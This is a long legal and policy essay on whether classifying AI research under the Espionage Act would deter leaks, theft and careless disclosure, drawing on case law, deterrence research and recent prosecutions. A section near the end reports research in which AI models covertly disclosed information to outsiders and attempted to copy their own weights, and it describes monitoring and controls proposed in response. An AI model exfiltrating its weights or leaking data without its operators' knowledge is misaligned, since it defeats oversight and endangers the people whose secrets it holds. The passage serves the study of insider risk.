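| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Anyone | Disclosure of Restricted Data, with intent or reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life with intent, 10 years with reason to believe |
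| Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 | Anyone | Taking or disclosing a trade secret, with intent or knowledge that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years |
| Trade-secret theft, 18 U.S.C. 1832 | Anyone | Taking or disclosing a trade secret, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner will be injured | 10 years |
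| Export-control law | Anyone | Willful export or release of controlled technology without a required license | 20 years |

Section 793, the main law against leaks, carries a maximum sentence of ten years, no longer than the maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft. The maximum is fifteen years for economic espionage and twenty for an export-control violation. Only people who spy for a foreign country, under section 794, face a much longer sentence than they could receive without classification. For everyone else, classification mainly changes what prosecutors have to prove.

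### What prosecutors no longer have to prove

Prosecutors in a trade-secret case must prove that the secret has economic value, which can have little to do with national security. Dongfan "Greg" Chung, a Boeing engineer, collected documents on the space shuttle and the Delta IV rocket for China. In *United States v. Chung* (2011), the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether his papers about a shuttle antenna that NASA had never installed were trade secrets, so it considered whether a list of tasks and working hours would help a competitor underbid Boeing.

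Under section 793, prosecutors don't have to show that a rival could profit from the information, or that the leaker meant to enrich anyone, hurt the company or help a foreign government.

The change matters most for leaks to the press. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent classified satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly*. He argued that Congress had written the Espionage Act for spies, not for people who talk to journalists. The Fourth Circuit appeals court rejected the argument in *United States v. Morison* (1988) and upheld his conviction. President Clinton later pardoned him.

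Classification would therefore largely close the gap that section 1832 leaves for an employee who gives a newspaper a memo about a new training method. The employee also could not count on a public interest defense. Mulligan and Elsea found that no court had ever acquitted a leaker on the ground that the disclosure's importance to the public justified it.

Section 793 can also apply to people who never worked for the company or the government. In 2005 prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, who had worked for a pro-Israel lobbying group, with conspiring to pass on defense information they had learned from officials. Neither man held a security clearance, but a federal judge allowed the prosecution to go ahead in August 2006. Secrecy News' *Recipients of "Leaks" May Be Prosecuted, Court Rules* (2006) called the ruling a "momentous expansion" of government authority. Prosecutors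 dropped the case in 2009, before a jury could decide it.

### When is an AI technique national defense information?

Prosecutors must instead convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the information relates to the national defense, a phrase Congress did not define. The Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a case about a Soviet agent who had bought reports from a naval investigator. Under that reading, it covers the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness".

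Lower courts have since narrowed it. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a man had gathered published information about American aviation for Germany. An appeals court held that the Act does not protect information the government has not tried to keep secret. The information must be "closely held". *Morison* added the requirement that disclosure be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy.

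Judges do not entirely agree that prosecutors must prove potential damage. In 2013 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly declined to require that proof as part of the definition, according to Emptywheel's *Espionage now with no damage envisioned* (2013). Prosecutors still had to show that the defendant reasonably believed the information could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

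A classification marking is evidence on these questions but does not settle them. In *United States v. Rosen*, a later opinion in the lobbyists' case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained that prosecutors must still prove that a classified document contains national defense information. The marking helps show that the government was guarding the information and thought its release dangerous. Judges tend to defer to the executive branch on both points. According to Ebert's law review article *Playing the Same Game* (2025), a defendant cannot use as a defense the argument that an official classified the document wrongly.

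"National security" is arguably broader than "national defense", which creates a difficulty for AI. An official might classify a method because it helps American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones, and a defendant could reply that a cheaper way to train a commercial chatbot has little to do with the armed forces. Ebert cites the scholar Daniel Larsen, who argues that the 1917 Congress understood "national defense" more narrowly than today's "national security". But the Supreme Court's definition in *Gorin* is wide, and would easily cover a technique that speeds up the training of models for cyberattacks or weapons design.

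Prosecutors would find it harder to show that a technique is closely held if several companies already know it. Defense lawyers would introduce published papers and call engineers from rival labs as witnesses, much as they do in trade-secret trials.

Proving the point can also mean revealing more of the secret. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge may let prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defense. In *Rosen*, the government proposed to show jurors the real documents while the public saw edited versions. Witnesses would have referred to "Country A", and static would have replaced secret passages in recordings. The judge rejected this plan, partly because the defense needed to compare the supposed secrets with public sources in detail. If prosecutors cannot find an acceptable substitute, they may have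 to choose between disclosing the evidence and risking dismissal of the charge. A ten-page description of a training method would be hard to summarize without giving away the idea or leaving the jury unable to judge it.

### What must the leaker have known?

Under Section 793, someone who discloses a document commits a crime only if they acted willfully, which courts have generally taken to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. If they disclosed information by word of mouth instead, they must also have had reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

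Code, memos and files of model weights would probably count as documents. The statute's list of physical items includes a "model", though Congress wrote it in 1917 and did not have neural networks in mind. An algorithmic insight that an engineer explains in conversation would count as information, so prosecutors would need the extra proof for the AI secrets that are easiest to carry away.

It is disputed how much more prosecutors must prove when no document changed hands. In *Rosen*, Judge T. S. Ellis held in 2006 that they must then show a "bad faith purpose" to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Not All Leaks of Classified Information Violate the Law* relied on this ruling to argue that officials who talk to reporters often commit no crime, since they seldom mean to hurt their country. An AI researcher who described a dangerous project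 to a journalist could make the same argument.

Later judges have been less favorable to defendants. John Kiriakou, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, was charged with disclosing defense information to journalists and wanted to show that he had acted from good motives. The judge in *United States v. Kiriakou* (2012) considered Ellis's reading but did not follow it, explaining in a *Memorandum Opinion* that the mental elements of section 793(d) leave no room for a good-faith defense. Kiriakou's training in the classification system made it reasonable to infer that he understood the risk. He eventually pleaded guilty under a different statute, which protects the identities of covert agents.

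Under the *Kiriakou* approach, the routine paperwork of classification helps prosecutors. A cleared engineer who has sat through security briefings, signed an agreement with the government and read documents marked "Secret" on every page would struggle to claim not to have known that the contents could do harm. An engineer at an ordinary company knows only that the employer wants the information kept private.

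Section 794 and the gathering offenses in section 793(a) to (c) require intent or reason to believe that the information "is to be used" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, whereas section 793(d) and (e) require only that it "could be used" that way. The Supreme Court held in *Gorin* that the stricter wording requires bad faith.

### Could prosecutors use the Espionage Act without classification?

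The main offenses do not mention classification, so some company secrets may already qualify as national defense information. The best support for this view is the case of Chung, none of whose documents were classified. He was convicted of economic espionage and of acting as an unregistered agent of China, and he was sentenced to 188 months in prison (Department of Justice, 2012).

Chung's sentence depended partly on the federal guidelines, which assign each crime a number called an offense level. No guideline covered acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so the trial judge had to choose the closest match. Chung wanted the guideline for economic crimes, which begins at level 6 and rises with the financial loss. For a first offender, the recommended sentence at level 6 is at most six months in prison. The judge chose the guideline for gathering national defense information, which begins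 at level 30, or roughly eight to ten years. If the material is top secret, it begins at level 35.

The Ninth Circuit approved, reasoning that the guideline has one category for top secret information and another for everything else, so the information need not be classified. Chung had passed nonpublic information about the F-15 fighter, the Chinook helicopter and other craft to Chinese officials, and the court thought this involved national defense information even though a contractor, not the government, held the documents.

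Chung's lawyer, John Cline, warned in a petition for rehearing that the same reasoning could extend to section 793 itself. He argued that section 793 covers only information closely held by the United States government, and that Boeing's unclassified files did not qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info* reports his claim that virtually every section 793 prosecution in the previous sixty years had involved classified information. The court denied the petition in December 2011.

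Cline has the better argument on AI. The Ninth Circuit was choosing a sentencing guideline "by analogy" for a different crime, not upholding a conviction under section 793. Chung also worked for a contractor on military and space projects, which had a plain link to national defense. Most AI training methods come from commercial research, and the government does nothing to keep them secret. A prosecutor could try section 793 against someone who leaked an unclassified method, but would have to persuade a court that a private company's precautions are enough. Classifying the method would provide evidence that the government itself was guarding it.

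Chung's sentence also shows how severe existing law can be. He received 188 months over unclassified company material, which is more than the maximum for a single count under section 793.

### Ding's conduct under section 793

Linwei Ding's case illustrates the difference in proof. Suppose the government had lawfully classified the Google files he copied as Secret, and Ding had official permission to use them at work. The second assumption is generous, because the government normally grants clearances only to American citizens, and Ding is not one. Without permission, he might never have seen the files.

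**Possession.** Ding would have held the files lawfully on Google's systems, as subsection (d) requires. Nobody had authorized him to keep copies in his personal cloud account, so prosecutors would probably use subsection (e) for those.

**National defense information** would be the most contested element. Ding's lawyers could argue that the files described commercial products for a commercial data center. Prosecutors would point to the Secret markings, the restricted access and the military uses of AI supercomputers. The jury could still side with Ding, but the government would start with a considerable advantage.

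The evidence of willfulness is strong, since Ding disguised his copying and did not mention the earlier uploads when Google's investigator questioned him. Because he took documents, prosecutors would not also have to prove that he had reason to believe the information could do harm.

Prosecutors might struggle to show that Ding gave the files to anyone. He told his Chinese colleagues that they could copy Google's platform, but that doesn't show he sent them the designs. Retention would be the simplest charge, because he kept the copies and did not hand them over to the government. Under subsection (d), keeping the files would be a crime only if he refused a demand from a government official entitled to receive them, while subsection (e) requires no demand. A request from Google's investigator would not count as a demand under subsection (d).

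The espionage convictions were undone over whether Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. To convict him of unlawful retention, prosecutors would not have to prove either, nor would they have to prove that he had plans for Chinese state customers or when he formed them.

Section 794 would be harder to use. His Chinese colleagues were citizens of a foreign country, but prosecutors would have to prove that he sent or tried to send them the information, and that he acted in bad faith. The argument about his motives would then be much the same as at the real trial.

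The maximum sentence for retention would be ten years a count, the same maximum Ding faced for trade-secret theft, but the recommended sentence could be quite different. The guideline that usually applies to willful retention or disclosure without an intent to spy begins at level 24 for material below Top Secret, which means 51 to 63 months for a first offender. It does not depend on the owner's financial loss. Export-control sentencing can also disregard financial loss. In one case, a man named Shih received 63 months over controlled chips before an appeal sent his sentence back for review. The Ninth Circuit considered whether the starting level should be 26, for evading national security controls, or 14.

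Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no loss. Under the national defense guideline, that argument would not have lowered his offense level, though Judge Chhabria could still have imposed a shorter sentence.

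## Do the added penalties deter people who mean to leak or steal?

Classifying Google's files might have brought Linwei Ding a longer sentence, but the sentence would have come after he had copied them. A penalty protects a secret only if people consider the penalty beforehand and decide not to take the risk. Their decision depends on whether they expect to get caught and what they hope to gain.

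### The expected penalty

Economists often describe the choice to commit a crime with a model that Gary Becker proposed in the 1960s. A would-be offender compares the gain from the crime with its expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment. A 10% chance of five years in prison and a 50% chance of one year both come to six months. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the chance of punishment deters a crime as much as doubling the sentence.

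The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer adds little. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found in a 2017 review that crime falls fairly reliably when police presence grows, while the evidence that harsher sentences reduce crime is weaker. Most of this research concerns ordinary offenses such as burglary and car theft. An AI engineer may plan further ahead than a car thief, so a long sentence might count for more. But the engineer would lose a career and a high salary in the first year of prison, so later years would add much less to the deterrent.

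Sales, in *Can Technology Prevent Leaks?*, an essay he wrote as a law professor, used Becker's model to explain why officials go on leaking in spite of the Espionage Act. He cited an estimate that prosecutors indict fewer than 0.3% of leakers. He also listed the twelve people whom the government had charged by 2015. Ten of those cases were complete, with a median sentence between 1.1 and 1.7 years. Taking the higher figures:

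0.003 × 1.7 years × 365 days = 1.9 days

The expected penalty for a leak was therefore about two days in prison.

Strictly, an expected value should use the mean sentence, which Sales puts at about 4.6 years, and that makes the expected penalty five days. But the mean is that high almost entirely because of the 35-year sentence a court-martial gave Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who sent a huge collection of documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama later commuted the sentence, and Manning served about seven years. Using seven years instead of 35 lowers the mean to 1.8 years and brings the expected penalty back to two days.

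At these odds, Congress could add little deterrence by raising the maximum sentence. Each extra year of prison adds about one day to the expected penalty, so even a forty-year sentence for everyone convicted would bring it to only six weeks.

Besides prison, a leaker risks losing a security clearance, which an agency can revoke without a trial. Sales notes that losing it usually ends a career in intelligence. Several people in the leak cases he discusses were former employees or outside contractors, who had less to fear from their agencies. He takes this as a hint that the threat of losing a job may deter current staff more than the threat of prison does.

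### Few leaks lead to charges

An intelligence agency that believes someone has illegally disclosed its secrets can send the Justice Department a report called a referral. *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (Aftergood, 2010) gives figures that the FBI provided to Congress, which show that agencies made 183 referrals from 2005 to 2009, and that the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Prosecutors had charged none of the 14 when the FBI compiled these figures, but they soon indicted Thomas Drake, an NSA official who was presumably one of them.

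Most referrals failed before an investigation began. Agencies often could not list everyone with authorized access to the leaked information, and investigators need that list to start. When investigators had enough to open a case, they identified a suspect about half the time. The FBI told Congress that administrative action might deter leakers better than prosecution, because indictments were so hard to obtain.

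Leak referrals averaged 39 a year from 2009 to 2016, then jumped to 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* gives 71 for 2019, and the Justice Department counted 55 in 2020. PolicyRisk's *Semiannual reports on investigations of unauthorized disclosures of classified information* explains that agencies must also report on their leak investigations every six months, but they send those reports to the congressional intelligence committees.

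The jump in referrals in 2017 doesn't show that leaks tripled. The CIA made 75 of that year's referrals, and most concerned leaks from before President Trump took office. David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's media-leak investigations until early 2018, told The Intercept that a higher percentage of the new referrals were too weak to investigate. The totals also don't measure how much each leaker disclosed. FAS lists only 33 referrals for 2010, when Manning's documents came out, and 55 for 2013, when NSA contractor Edward Snowden's did.

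Deterrence is just as hard to find in these numbers. Referrals fell to 18 in 2015, two years after Manning's sentence, and fear of prison may have played a part. But in 2013 the Justice Department had also said it would explore ways for agencies to handle leaks internally, such as withdrawing clearances. Agencies may simply have reported fewer leaks.

The Justice Department charged eight people with leaking to the press during Trump's first term, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). That is about one prosecution for every 42 of the 334 referrals from 2017 to 2020, or 2.4%. This rate is eight times the 0.3% in Sales's essay, mainly because agencies never refer most leaks.

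### Sentences since 2024

Some recent sentences have been far longer than the ones Sales collected. The table lists prominent cases from 2024 to 2026, including people who leaked to the press, spies, and people who mishandled secrets.

| Defendant | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Schulte | Gave CIA hacking tools to WikiLeaks | 40 years (February 2024), partly for child sexual abuse images |
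| Jack Teixeira | Posted military documents in an online chat group | 15 years (November 2024) |
| Korbein Schultz | Sold Army documents to a buyer he suspected of working for China | 7 years (April 2025) |
| Asif Rahman | Disclosed Top Secret documents that later appeared on social media | 37 months (June 2025) |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones | Accused of giving classified reports to a journalist | Indicted (January 2026) |
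| Nathan Laatsch | Passed on secrets meant for an allied government | Guilty plea (August 2026) |
| Kevin Luke | Disclosed military strike plans | Guilty plea, with a maximum of 10 years |
| John Bolton | Emailed notes containing classified information to his wife and daughter | 6 months (December 2026) |

The median of the five sentences is seven years, at least four times Sales's figure. The comparison is loose because prominent cases tend to be serious. But at a 0.3% chance of indictment, even a seven-year sentence gives an expected penalty of about eight days.

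Prosecutors don't always get the sentence they want. They sought a five-year sentence for Bolton, a former national security adviser, partly because a hacker linked to Iran had broken into his email. ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) reports that the judge gave him six months, although some of the material concerned intelligence sources and methods. Bolton also agreed to forfeit $2.25 million, roughly what he had earned from his memoir.

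Some offenses are rarely prosecuted. By August 2026, TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that tracks federal prosecutions, had recorded two prosecutions that fiscal year under section 798, the statute on codes and communications intelligence.

### Files leave traces

The two-day figure is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who stole model weights. The 0.3% estimate covers every kind of leak, including the many conversations in which senior officials tell reporters something they shouldn't. These leaks are hard to trace, and the government often doesn't want to trace them. Sales distinguishes them from leaks by junior staff who download documents, and thinks technical controls are much better suited to stopping the downloads.

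Paul Rosenzweig, a former federal prosecutor, made a similar point to The Intercept. Government computers record who opens or prints a document, cameras record who enters a room, and phones and email leave further evidence. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a secret report on Russian hacking and sent it to a news site. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had used a work computer to email the site. She received 63 months in prison, according to Splinter's *Leaks of Classified Information Have Apparently Spiked Under Trump*.

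The government caught Rahman, a CIA analyst, about as quickly. He pleaded guilty three months after disclosing classified documents, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* (2025).

Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer with a Top Secret clearance, worked for a government contractor in Maryland. WMAR's *Maryland U.S. Navy Vet turned contractor accused of stealing secret national defense* (2026) reports that the FBI accuses him of viewing classified intelligence reports about a foreign country without authorization at least four times, starting on October 28, 2025. According to the indictment, he printed or copied material from such reports, took it out of the secure facility where he worked, and shared it with a journalist through an encrypted messaging app.

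Agents arrested him on January 8, ten weeks after the first of those occasions and one day after the last. They found a document marked Secret in his car. His phone held messages to the reporter, including one saying he was going quiet "just to see if anyone starts asking questions", according to the Justice Department. If the account is accurate, he was watching for signs of an investigation, as one would expect of a leaker from Nagin's research, but the risk did not stop him. He faces up to ten years on each of six counts.

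For people who copy files, the expected penalty could therefore be hundreds of times longer than two days. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the share of open investigations in which the FBI identified a suspect, Rahman's sentence of 37 months gives an expected penalty of about a year and a half. Each extra year of prison would then add six months to the expected penalty, so a longer sentence might deter someone.

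Suppose one engineer copies a file of model weights for a foreign startup, with a 50% chance of punishment, and another explains a training technique to a friend at a rival lab over dinner, with a 0.3% chance. Suppose also that each would get about a year under trade-secret law, as Ding did, and five years under the Espionage Act. Classification would then raise the expected penalty from six months to two and a half years for the first engineer, and from about one day to five or six days for the second. If a well-equipped rival wants algorithmic insights most, the added penalty does the least to deter the leaks that would help that rival most.

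The 50% is only an assumption. The cases that reach court are those in which investigators succeeded, and nobody knows how many people copied files and were never caught. Google also kept logs, but it took nineteen months to notice Ding's first uploads.

Logs also miss anyone who avoids making a digital copy. The Jewish Press' *Former US Defense Staffer Pleads Guilty to Leaking Intelligence to American Ally* (2026) reports the plea of Laatsch, who worked in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for insider threats. When prosecutors charged him, they said he had copied secrets by hand onto notepaper and carried them out. The FBI found him through a tip that he had offered information to a foreign government.

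Classification may increase the chance that leakers and thieves get caught. A company that discovers a theft of trade secrets can keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or a drop in its share price, but a contractor that loses classified information must report the loss to the government, so the FBI is more likely to hear about it.

Prosecutors have reasons to avoid a trial over classified information. The Justice Department asks agencies eleven questions about a leak, including whether the published material is true and whether they could declassify it for a prosecution. An agency may let a leaker go rather than confirm that the secret was genuine. Defendants can exploit this reluctance by demanding further secrets as evidence, a tactic lawyers call "graymail". Seven of the ten completed cases on Sales's list ended in plea agreements, which spared the government that risk but usually meant a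 lighter sentence.

A company can install logs, alarms and cameras without the government classifying anything. Much of the deterrent effect of a long prison sentence comes from that monitoring, because it raises the chance of being caught, and only the sentence depends on the Espionage Act.

### Which motives can prison reach?

The same penalty affects people differently, depending on why they want to take a secret.

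#### Money and careers

An engineer who takes files to a better job at another American lab is probably the easiest person to deter. Such an engineer usually wants to keep their home, savings and reputation, and the police could still arrest them. But they already risk prison under trade-secret law. Classification would make a conviction easier and might also deter the new employer, since managers who knowingly accepted classified files would risk prosecution too.

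People are harder to deter when a foreign state offers them money. Aschenbrenner's imagined offer of $100 million comes to $20 million for each year of an expected five-year penalty. Most engineers would presumably refuse, but a foreign state needs only one to accept. An engineer who stayed in the United States would struggle to spend that much without attracting attention, and a court could confiscate any payment from a foreign government. The offer is therefore most tempting to someone ready to leave the country.

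#### Flight abroad

The maximum sentence hardly matters to someone who escapes abroad. Snowden flew to Hong Kong before the NSA knew what he had taken and has lived in Russia since 2013. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or mainland China. Many AI researchers at American labs were born abroad and have families and job prospects in other countries, so they might give up less by leaving than Snowden did.

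Friendlier countries may also refuse to extradite. Sales explains that extradition treaties normally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and that many exclude "political" offenses, which may include leaks of state secrets. Trade-secret theft looks more like ordinary crime. In 2018 Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to the United States on charges of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. Prosecutors who wanted a fugitive back from Europe might do better to charge trade-secret theft, even if the stolen file was classified.

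#### Loyalty and conviction

In a study for a Defense Department research center, Katherine Herbig examined Americans caught spying between 1947 and 2007. She found that about four in five of those who began after 1990 received no payment, and that divided loyalty had become a more common motive than money. A person who feels a duty to another country may accept a risk that they would not take for money.

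In the 1980s, American intelligence agencies began interviewing imprisoned spies for a study called Project Slammer. Many had felt that security rules did not really apply to them, and some had reasoned that if the information were important, it would have been harder to steal. Visible security might have deterred these people more than adding ten years to the maximum sentence. But the study could include only people who had spied, not those who had considered it and been deterred by the threat of prison without telling anyone.

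People who leak on principle can be just as hard to deter. Manning and Snowden leaked despite the threat of prison, and Snowden did so during the Obama administration's well-publicized series of prosecutions. Sales also describes a former CIA officer who, under the pen name Ishmael Jones, published a book criticizing the agency after it refused him permission. A court could take his profits, but he had already given them to the children of dead soldiers.

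Perez-Lugones seems to have had a political motive. He told investigators he was angry about "recent government activity", a prosecutor said at a hearing reported in CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'* (2026). People with strong political beliefs can still fear prison, and that fear has no doubt kept some who share his anger quiet. Sales thinks the Espionage Act has stopped an unknown but real number of leaks and that it strengthens intelligence staff's disapproval of leaking. But he doubts it will be enough to stop a determined person who holds the most sensitive secrets.

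#### Coercion

A foreign government can also threaten an engineer's relatives. An engineer who believes that refusing will send a parent to jail may risk an American prison sentence of any length.

Harsh penalties could even help foreign handlers coerce employees. An engineer who has handed over one harmless-looking document has already committed a crime, and a handler can threaten to expose it unless the engineer hands over more. A higher penalty for that first mistake makes it harder to confess. A company or government that wants frightened employees to come forward needs to offer them protection and some hope of leniency.

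### Employees who report safety problems

The threat of prison is likely to deter cautious, law-abiding employees more than determined spies, and some of those employees may have good reason to speak. For example, a researcher might believe that a lab has hidden a test showing that its new model can help people make biological weapons. Today, telling someone outside the company might break an NDA, but there are several legal ways to do it. Federal law gives immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, and a California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general.

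If an official had classified the test results, the researcher could not simply hand them to a lawyer or a state attorney general, because neither would normally be entitled to see them. Lawful routes would remain, such as a report to a federal inspector general or, for some contractors, to the congressional intelligence committees. The researcher would have to know which route applied and trust the people who received the report. A mistake could lead to a felony charge, and the researcher could not count on a public interest defense.

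Aschenbrenner's firing shows how easily people can disagree about what counts as confidential. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, he had shared a brainstorming paper on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. If the subject had been classified, he might have had to defend himself to a prosecutor.

An investigation can do harm even if it ends without charges. As The Intercept points out, the target may lose a job, spend heavily on lawyers and serve as a warning to colleagues. In 2018 a federal watchdog warned that programs to monitor government staff for insider threats could discourage lawful whistleblowing.

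Employees may also suspect that officials use leak inquiries to punish critics. Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in protest over the war in Iran, and Semafor then reported that the FBI was investigating him for allegedly sharing classified information. Semafor's sources said the inquiry had begun before he resigned. *The New York Times* reported that FBI Director Kash Patel had ordered polygraph tests of his staff, which Patel denied to the Senate in May 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. An employee deciding whether to report a problem, like any outsider, cannot easily tell whether such inquiries are justified.

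The harm to safety could be considerable. A lab's own staff are often the first to notice that a model behaves dangerously or that managers have skipped a test, and outsiders would have fewer ways to check once the results were secret. Sales recommends that agencies combine tighter controls with stronger protection for whistleblowers and less unnecessary classification. A law that classified AI research could include such protection for whistleblowers by naming cleared officials whom any employee could approach with a safety concern without first asking the employer.

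### AI agents

Some insiders are AI models rather than people. AI companies now use their own models as agents that write code, search internal documents and run experiments, often with little supervision, so an agent may have access to as many secrets as an engineer does. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same is becoming true in government and describes models running on the Defense Department's classified networks.

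Pistillo and colleagues list several ways a model could cause a leak. It might disclose a secret by mistake. In research tests, models have also reported information to outsiders without telling their operators, and have attempted to copy their own weights to another machine. Pistillo and colleagues stress that a model which behaves this way in an artificial test will not necessarily do so in normal use.

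The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, because the agent has no liberty or salary to lose and the Espionage Act punishes people. Prosecutors could charge an employee who told an agent to steal a file, but if the agent disclosed the file without that instruction, there might be nobody to charge. Most of the government's rules on insider risk also refer to "a person" or "personnel", so Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to extend them to AI. They recommend testing models for harmful behavior before giving them access, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if monitoring fails.

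Agents could also make human thieves harder to catch. An engineer might ask an agent to summarize every document on a training method, a request that could look like ordinary work. The log would record that the agent opened the files, and investigators would have to find out who gave the instruction and why.

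## Do they prevent careless disclosure and publication?

The threat of prison can deter only people who know they are about to break a rule, and many people who disclose secrets do not realize they are doing so. A researcher may reveal too much when answering questions after a talk, or an engineer may put the wrong file into a software update. Classification can prevent such mistakes only if it makes people notice that they are handling a secret, or if it leads someone to catch the mistake before the information becomes public.

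### How AI secrets slip out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts on AI research and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts rated how feasible it would be to steal an insight by various methods, for attackers ranging from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a leading state with $1 billion. They worried most about methods that work through people, including staff who give something away in casual conversation, at a conference or at a party. A spy can encourage such slips by asking friendly questions.

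The experts thought that even the amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as a misconfigured system or an exposed password, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. Many researchers also work at home, in shared offices or while traveling, where a stranger can read their screens. A company's own AI coding assistant, if it has access to all of the company's code, might show an employee material from a project they are not allowed to see.

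These ratings are opinions, so they don't measure how often such slips happen. But AI companies have had some well-documented accidents.

On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), a public release of the tool included a file that should have stayed private. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held about 500,000 lines of code, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports. People copied the code to other sites within hours and found dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released. Anthropic blamed "human error" and said that no customer data had leaked. The code did not include the weights of the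 models that Claude Code uses.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about Mythos, a powerful model it had not yet announced (Fortune, 2026). The company attributed that leak to a mistake in setting up the software that manages its web pages, according to BeyondMachines.

Model weights have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Whoever posted the link presumably meant to, but Meta had been careless in giving copies to so many people it could not supervise. Meta asked websites to take the files down but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

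The threat of prison would probably have done little to prevent Anthropic's accidents, because the staff involved did not know they were publishing anything secret, though it might have led their managers to add another check before each release. Classification would have kept LLaMA's weights from researchers without clearances, and classified code would not have been on a computer that sends updates to the public. These protections come from rules about access and storage, which would work even if the penalty for breaking them were only dismissal. An official would also be unlikely to classify a program that Anthropic distributes to its customers.

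### The crime of gross negligence

Prosecutors have hardly ever used section 793(f), the Espionage Act's gross negligence offense. In 2016 FBI Director James Comey told Congress that it had been used once in 99 years, in a case that involved espionage (Fortune, 2016). The defendant, FBI agent James J. Smith, had shared classified information with an informant during a long affair, and she was passing it to the Chinese government. Smith pleaded guilty and received three years of probation, according to Good Morning America.

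Comey's count seems to leave out military courts. In a 2018 report, the Justice Department's Inspector General listed Smith's case and five courts-martial under the gross negligence clause, along with two related military cases. Even counting these cases, prosecutors have used the clause less than once a decade.

Several of the military defendants did more than make a mistake. One stuffed classified documents down his pants and walked out with them. Another took home material he was supposed to destroy and left it in a neighborhood dumpster. A third, named Roller, accidentally put two classified documents in his gym bag, but when he found them later, he left them in his garage. The case closest to simple forgetfulness involved a man who mixed two classified messages with his personal mail, carried them to a friend's room in Alaska and forgot them in a desk drawer.

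The negligence clause is rarely used, partly because the Justice Department reads it narrowly. When Congress debated the law in 1917, Representative Andrew Volstead said the negligence would have to be "so gross as almost to suggest deliberate intention" before a jury would convict. Since at least 2008, the department has required proof that the accused knew the information was classified. Its prosecutors also thought a court might strike the clause down as unconstitutionally vague if they used it against someone who never realized he or she had removed a secret.

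The department declined to prosecute two such cases in 2008. One concerned Alberto Gonzales, a former attorney general, who had kept notes about a secret NSA surveillance program in an unapproved safe and may have taken them home. The other concerned a federal prosecutor who had shipped boxes of papers home from a posting abroad. Many of the papers were classified and some were badly marked, but he said he had not meant to send any secrets.

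An AI researcher who mentions a classified training method in a talk without realizing it is classified would face little risk of prosecution under section 793(f). If the researcher knew it was classified, prosecutors could charge willful disclosure under section 793(d) instead. The gross negligence clause in section 793(f) adds very little to what they can charge under section 793(d).

The duty in section 793(f) to report a known loss may matter more. In *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), a civilian employee took home an analysis marked Secret to proofread. His cousin secretly photographed part of it with a Soviet-supplied camera. When the employee found out, he accepted $1,000 to keep quiet. Taking the analysis home was careless, but he was charged with failing to report what his cousin had done. An AI engineer who discovers a classified file in the wrong place has a similar reason to report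 it.

### Clinton's emails and Hegseth's messages

The best-known decision not to prosecute concerned Hillary Clinton, who used private email servers for official business while she was secretary of state from 2009 to 2013. The FBI found seven email chains about matters classified as Top Secret at the time. In July 2016 Comey called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless" but recommended no charges. His first draft had said "grossly negligent", the statute's language, but his staff worried that using the term without recommending charges would cause confusion.

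The prosecutors' reasons appear in the report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. None of the emails had proper classification headings, and only three chains had any markings, on one or two paragraphs each. The senders were writing to other officials for work and often tried to "talk around" the secret parts. They used ordinary email because they needed to reach senior officials quickly, sometimes at night or over a holiday, when those officials could not use a classified system. The prosecutors found no evidence that Clinton or the senders knew the emails contained classified information.

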